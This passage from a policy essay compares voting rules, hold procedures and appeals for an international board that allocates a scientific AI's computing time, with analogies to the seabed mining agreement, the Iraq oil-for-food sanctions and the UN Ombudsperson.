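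If the blocs fail to agree, last year's shares continue. That favours the blocs that did well last year, so the charter allows it only once. After a second failure, every share shrinks by a tenth, and the panel gives the freed time to the questions whose answers would help the most countries. The cut has to be small, because a bloc that expected to do better from the panel than from a deal would have a reason to stall.

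Ordinary queries are too numerous for a board vote, so the panel decides them. It has ten working days for each query, and if it makes no decision, the query counts as approved. An approval stands unless seven members of *each* bloc reject it within five working days. As with a charter change, both blocs reach seven votes in 2.95% of patterns, so the approval stands in the other 97.0%. If seven members of *either* bloc could reject it, it would stand only when both blocs fell short of seven. Each bloc falls short in 82.8% of patterns, so both do in 0.828² = 68.6%.

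The difference matters most when one side is united. Suppose all ten funders and hosts reject a Kenyan query because the answer might help a competitor. The query fails under the second rule, but it survives under the first as long as four members of the LMIC bloc refuse to join them.

The *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI* (1994), a treaty on deep-sea mining, already contains a rule of this kind. It governs the International Seabed Authority, whose 36-member Council decides who may explore or mine the ocean floor beyond national waters. When a commission of experts recommends approving a plan, the plan is approved unless two-thirds of the Council, including a majority in each of its four chambers, reject it. The plan also counts as approved if the Council does not decide within 60 days.

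Three of the four chambers have only four members each: large consumers of the minerals, large investors in seabed mining, and large exporters. Each of these chambers rejects a plan only if at least three members vote no, which happens in 5 of 16 voting patterns. All three reject it in (5/16)³ = 3.1% of patterns, so at least 96.9% of approvals survive, almost the same figure as for the model board. But the rule benefits the investors, because any two of the four can save a mining plan that the other 34 members oppose. On the model board, saving a query takes four members of a bloc, so two companies or governments could not do it.

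The four rules compare as follows when members toss coins separately and when each bloc votes as a unit:

| Rule on the model board | Separate votes | Each bloc votes as a unit |
|---|---|---|
| Charter: seven of each bloc must agree | 2.95% | 25% |
| Yearly shares: six of each bloc must agree | 14.2% | 25% |
| Lifting a hold: stands unless seven of either bloc reject | 68.6% | 25% |
| Ordinary query: stands unless seven of each bloc reject | 97.0% | 75% |

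Only the last rule keeps working when the blocs stop cooperating. The third rule gives a united bloc a veto, which is hard to justify for a research question about soil but easier to justify for one about a virus.

### Why a dangerous query should start from no

Approving a pointless question about soil wastes some of the body's computing time, while delaying a good one may cause a farmer to lose a season. Neither mistake is grave, and delay is the more common danger, so a question should count as approved if the panel doesn't respond. But if the software or a panel member flags a query as dangerous, the body should withhold the answer unless the panel approves its release, because a release is irreversible.

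The sanctions on Iraq show how far holds can spread. The oil-for-food programme (1996 to 2003) let Iraq sell oil and spend the proceeds on civilian goods. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iraq*, any member of the UN sanctions committee could put a contract on hold, and the United States often did so for dual-use goods (civilian goods with possible military uses). UN News' *Iraq* reported at one point that the committee was holding contracts worth about $3.7 billion. The contracts newly put on hold that week included water pumps, generators and laboratory equipment.

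The Security Council changed the procedure in 2002. Technical experts got ten working days to check each contract against a list of sensitive goods, and if they took no action, the contract counted as approved (United Nations, *Security Council Approves List of Revised Sanctions on Iraq*, 2002). If they found a listed item, they had to explain the finding in writing, and only that item went to the committee. The rest of the contract could go ahead. The country or agency that had submitted the contract could ask the experts to reconsider in light of new technical information, and could also have the committee told how a refusal would affect Iraqi civilians.

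An allocation body could copy almost all of this, including splitting a request so that one part can be approved while another is reviewed. A laboratory that asks how a virus enters cells and which existing drugs might stop it could get the second answer while reviewers consider the first. The last step, which treated even a listed item as approved if the committee stayed silent for ten working days, is a worse model. The UN could at least plan to have inspectors check where a pump ended up, but nobody can track where an answer goes once somebody has read it.

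According to the Congressional Research Service, the United States and Britain placed many holds on dual-use goods for Iraq because there were no weapons inspectors in the country between 1998 and 2002. An allocation body might likewise give a laboratory more access to the AI if it accepts inspectors.

On the model board, the software or any two panel members can immediately place a hold on an answer, but they cannot lift it. Lifting it requires the agreement of four of five reviewers who had no part in placing it, at least two of them from LMICs. The reviewers have ten working days to decide, or 48 hours during an outbreak. If they miss the deadline, the hold stays and an independent appeals officer appoints new reviewers. If they decide to release the answer, seven members of either bloc on the Board can keep the hold in place by acting within five working days, or 24 hours during an outbreak.

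Either bloc should have this power because their concerns may differ. A funder may worry about weapons, and a neighbouring country about a laboratory leak. Requiring a Board vote to lift a hold would go too far, because seven votes in each bloc are so hard to get that most holds would become permanent. The host government should not be able to lift a hold alone, because it could then release to its own scientists what it withholds from those of other countries.

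### Four disputes

The outcomes under the three boards would be roughly these:

| Dispute | Model board | Contribution-weighted board | Board with independents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The host cuts off a country | Host wins at once; penalty after ten working days | Host wins at once | Host wins at once; censure at the next meeting |
| LMICs want queries reserved for neglected diseases | Any five funders or hosts can delay it by a year | Largest contributor decides at one meeting | LMICs win at one meeting if four independents agree |
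| A major funder leaves | The others continue with less money after a year's notice | The others continue at half size, if at all | The others continue with less money after a year's notice |
| An applicant says a refusal was biased | Reviewers decide in 15 to 45 working days; seven of either bloc can block release | Largest contributor can overrule the reviewers at any time | Reviewers decide in 15 to 45 working days; 11 members can block release |

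**The host cuts off a country.** Suppose the panel approves a Kenyan laboratory's queries about a crop disease, and the host government orders the operator to stop serving Kenya. The host has the computers, so it gets its way at first under any voting rule.

On the model board, the host and four allies in its own bloc could block any penalty that needed six votes. The charter should therefore make the penalty automatic unless the Board cancels it. The host might have ten working days to give its reasons to reviewers with security clearance. If it gave none, or the reviewers found them inadequate, the body would stop paying the host and move Kenya's queries to a computer elsewhere. The Board could cancel the penalty only if seven members of each bloc objected to it, so the host would need support from the LMIC bloc as well as its own.

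Such a deadline would have achieved little in June 2026, when the US government cut off foreign users of Anthropic's two most advanced models. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) says officials had reportedly found ways to bypass the models' safeguards. *Anthropic Disables Top-Tier AI Models After US Order Limiting Foreign Access* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, the order gave no specific details of the concern. A deadline of ten working days would have expired on 26 June, four days before the government lifted the controls.

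A spare copy of the AI is more useful than a procedure when the interruption is that short. *For South-east Asia, the AI race is about access, not supremacy* (opinion article, The Straits Times, 2026) argues that the region needs continuously available, politically accessible AI more than it needs the most capable model. By that standard, Kenya might prefer an older model running in two countries to the newest one running in only one.

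Forethought's plan partly does this. It would put half of the computers outside the United States and give the leaders of every founding country a switch to shut the data centres down. The switches would defend against a host that tries to seize the system, but they would not help Kenya, which wants the computers to stay on. The United States could not formally strip Kenya of its good standing without the support of five other founders, but it could still cut the connection. The board with independents could censure the host most quickly, because its seven LMIC members and four independents make a majority, but a censure would not get Kenya's queries answered.

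**LMICs seek reserved queries.** Suppose LMIC members want to reserve 15% of long investigations for neglected diseases, which mainly affect poor people and attract little commercial research. On the model board, they need six votes from funders and hosts. If five refuse, the old shares continue, and the next chance comes a year later. The LMICs can trade votes, because the funders also need six LMIC votes for their own preferred shares. The LMICs could instead try to write the reserve into the charter. That would take a seventh funder vote and another six months, but then any four members of the LMIC bloc could protect it.

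The largest contributor to the contribution-weighted board could grant the reserve at a single meeting and take it away a year later. It might well grant it, because it would give up little and gain considerable goodwill.

The board with independents is the best of the three at settling this dispute. If LMICs all vote yes, funders all vote no and each independent votes by coin toss, the reserve gets the necessary 11 votes half the time. On the model board, it always fails. But this advantage depends on the low threshold. If the decision needed 14 votes, all seven independents would have to side with the LMICs, which would happen one time in 128. Governments that add independent members to break deadlocks will gain little if they keep a two-thirds rule.

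**A major funder leaves.** If a government that pays 30% of the budget withdraws, no voting rule can replace the money. A charter can require a year's notice and a financial reserve, though a departing government may ignore the notice requirement.

An empty seat also changes the chance of agreeing on yearly shares. When the funder bloc has nine members, that chance falls from 14.2% to 9.6% if the bloc still needs six votes, and rises to 18.8% if five are enough. Depending on the rule, the remaining members could have reason to delay filling the seat or to fill it quickly, so the charter should give it to the next-largest funder after a fixed period, say 60 days.

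Under Forethought's plan, the project would lose most of its equity and half of its computers if the United States left. The other eight founders might still be able to continue at half the size, because each founder would hold an encrypted part of the AI model, if that proves technically possible, and any six of the nine could unlock it. The model board should copy this arrangement because it is more exposed to departures. A funder with one vote out of 20 may have no way to get what it wants except by threatening to leave, which a funder with 52% of the votes seldom needs to do.

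**An applicant alleges bias.** Suppose the panel refuses a Nigerian laboratory's question about how the Lassa virus enters cells, and the laboratory says a European laboratory got an answer to a similar question. New reviewers review the case within ten working days. If they decide to release the answer, the Board's five days bring the total to 15. If they uphold the refusal, the laboratory can complain to the appeals officer, who has 20 working days to compare the two cases. The officer cannot release a dangerous answer but can order another review, which brings the total to 45 working days. Under the 2002 rules for Iraq, a contract with a listed item could take 40. In an outbreak, a release takes three days.

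Refusal rates alone will not settle whether the panel is biased. Suppose it refuses half of all pathogen queries and 5% of the rest, whoever asks:

| | Pathogen queries | Other queries | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 queries from LMICs | 60 | 40 | 30 + 2 = 32 |
| 100 queries from rich countries | 20 | 80 | 10 + 4 = 14 |

Low- and middle-income countries (LMICs) face more than twice as many refusals as other countries, even though the panel treats similar queries alike. A biased panel could also produce equal totals, so the appeals officer has to compare similar queries rather than totals. This requires seeing the secret reasons for each decision.

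The UN's independent Ombudsperson does comparable work, reviewing cases at the request of people whom the Security Council has placed on its Islamic State and Al-Qaida sanctions list. By September 2024, 102 requests had gone through the full process and the sanctions committee had granted 71 of them, according to the UN Office of the Ombudsperson's *Report of the Office of the Ombudsperson* (2024). The committee can overturn the Ombudsperson's recommendation in some circumstances, but by mid-2024 it had never done so, according to the United Nations. This record shows that governments will repeatedly accept an outsider's judgement on a security matter, but not that most listings were wrong, since people with a good case are probably more likely to apply.

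The Ombudsperson had 22 standing arrangements for seeing governments' classified information. These settle in advance how a government may share secrets and how much of them a report may reveal, which saves time during a case. Even so, seven governments did not reply in the two cases completed during the six months covered by the report. An allocation body would also need a rule for governments that do not reply. If a government objects to a query on secret grounds and does not show them to the appeals officer in time, the officer should ignore the objection. The government could still try to persuade six other members of its bloc to keep the hold.

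On the contribution-weighted board, the largest contributor can override all of this in either direction. On the board with independents, funders need four independents' votes to keep a hold in place against the reviewers' advice.

### Whether hosts would accept half the votes

Forethought gives the United States a majority because it thinks nothing else is feasible. The United States leads in AI, and the most likely alternative to an international project is one that the United States controls anyway. Forethought calls its short list of founders "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but says the list may be the only way to get any meaningful international control.

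This is probably right for a project to build the most powerful AI in the world, because a government in the lead has little reason to give up half of the control. But the host could assign the model board only a limited pool of computing time, perhaps 5% of capacity, and use the rest as it liked. Within the pool, hosts and funders could still block any change to the charter and keep any hold in place. LMICs might gain more from half of the votes over a small pool than from a tiny fraction of the votes over all of the capacity.

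LMICs also have something to offer. A scientific AI needs data on diseases that are rare in rich countries, and people have to test its suggestions where patients have those diseases. A host that wants the data and the testing has a reason to share power, although it may find it easier to bargain with a few countries separately.

The 1994 agreement on seabed mining gave investors and consumers their own chambers, partly to persuade industrial countries to join. Most did, but the United States has never ratified it, and the International Seabed Authority went ahead without its largest potential member. A body allocating a scientific AI might have to do the same, starting with a less capable system and a host that needs partners, such as the Canadian and German backers of LawZero.

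### Whether blocs harden divisions

Separate voting blocs encourage members to see themselves as two camps. The Green Climate Fund's Board has often split along bloc lines, and the model board would deadlock too if both of its blocs voted as units. Some of its members will have more in common with members of the other bloc than with their own. Brazil and a funder with tropical territories may both want answers about dengue. India and Malawi may disagree about how soon to publish a promising compound, since India has a large drug industry and Malawi does not.

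The model board limits the damage by using bloc votes sparingly. Members of both blocs sit together on the panels, and most queries never reach a vote. The problem remains for yearly shares. A reasonable compromise would be to call in seven independent members only after two failed votes, and let a simple majority of all 27 decide. If each bloc voted as a unit against the other, four independents could settle the matter. Both blocs would have to trust whoever chose the independents, so the independents should be appointed before anyone knows what the dispute will be.

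Some countries, such as China, might qualify both as developing countries and as hosts. Under the seabed agreement, a country that meets the criteria for several groups may represent only one of them when it votes. On the model board, a country that runs its own copy of the AI should sit with the hosts, whatever its income.

Larger middle-income countries might dominate the LMIC bloc even without China, because they have more scientists, bigger delegations and more to offer as allies. The model board therefore reserves three seats for LICs. Those three members need one ally to block a change to the charter and two to block the yearly shares. Three of seven government seats is generous, since LICs have roughly a tenth of the population of all LMICs. The seabed agreement has a similar but weaker provision. Six of its Council seats must cover a list of special interests, which includes the least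 developed states.

Reserved seats let LICs block a bad division of computing time, but to obtain a good one they need the support of the rest of their bloc and six funders. A minimum share guaranteed in the charter would protect them better, though they would also need staff to make use of it. The experience of existing boards suggests that two paid analysts for each LMIC constituency would help members keep up with the board papers. A third could help laboratories write their queries. Incomplete paperwork can look like a security risk. UN News notes that members of the Iraq sanctions committee often cited missing technical specifications when they put a contract on hold. In the Ombudsperson's process, 64 of the 111 applicants had lawyers, and a university with no experience of security reviews should have someone in a similar role.

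### Politics inside the panel

A rule that lets 97% of approvals survive protects a panel from political pressure, whether the panel is good or bad. Governments that lose the power to decide queries will take more interest in who sits on the panel, what its members may consider and where they set the limit on risk, all of which are harder for outsiders to see than a vote.

So the Board should keep control of the panel's membership and criteria, and decide both openly. The Global Fund does something similar. Under its *Terms of Reference of the Technical Review Panel* (2025), the experts are appointed by its Strategy Committee, where donors and implementers have equal votes. The model board would appoint its experts by six votes in each bloc. The 2002 rules for Iraq also called for experts from "the broadest possible geographical base", which would matter even more for a body whose experts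 decide what counts as a suspicious question.

The panel should publish its full reasons for decisions on ordinary queries. For a hold, it could publish the field, the dates, how many reviewers agreed and whether any government had objected, and leave the dangerous details to the appeals officer. It should also publish refusal rates for each type of query, broken down by country, so outsiders could make the comparison the Nigerian laboratory would need. These measures would not expose a reviewer who gives a false reason for a refusal, but rotating reviewers among countries and giving the appeals officer access to old cases would make giving one riskier.

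Panels also need regular review. The Global Fund's Office of the Inspector General examined the Technical Review Panel after almost 20 years and found that the Fund needed to reassess the panel's mandate and strengthen oversight of it. The Fund later revised the panel's terms for the 2026–2028 grants. Because AI changes so fast, a review every three years would be better than one every 20, and the list of dangerous subjects might need revising every six months.

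A sunset clause, under which the panel's powers expire unless the Board renews them, would force members to carry out such a review. It would also let any five members of either bloc shut the panel down by refusing to renew it, and they could demand something unrelated in exchange for their votes. The safer version replaces a third of the experts every year and requires an outside review every three years, but the panel keeps working under its old terms until six members of each bloc agree on new ones.
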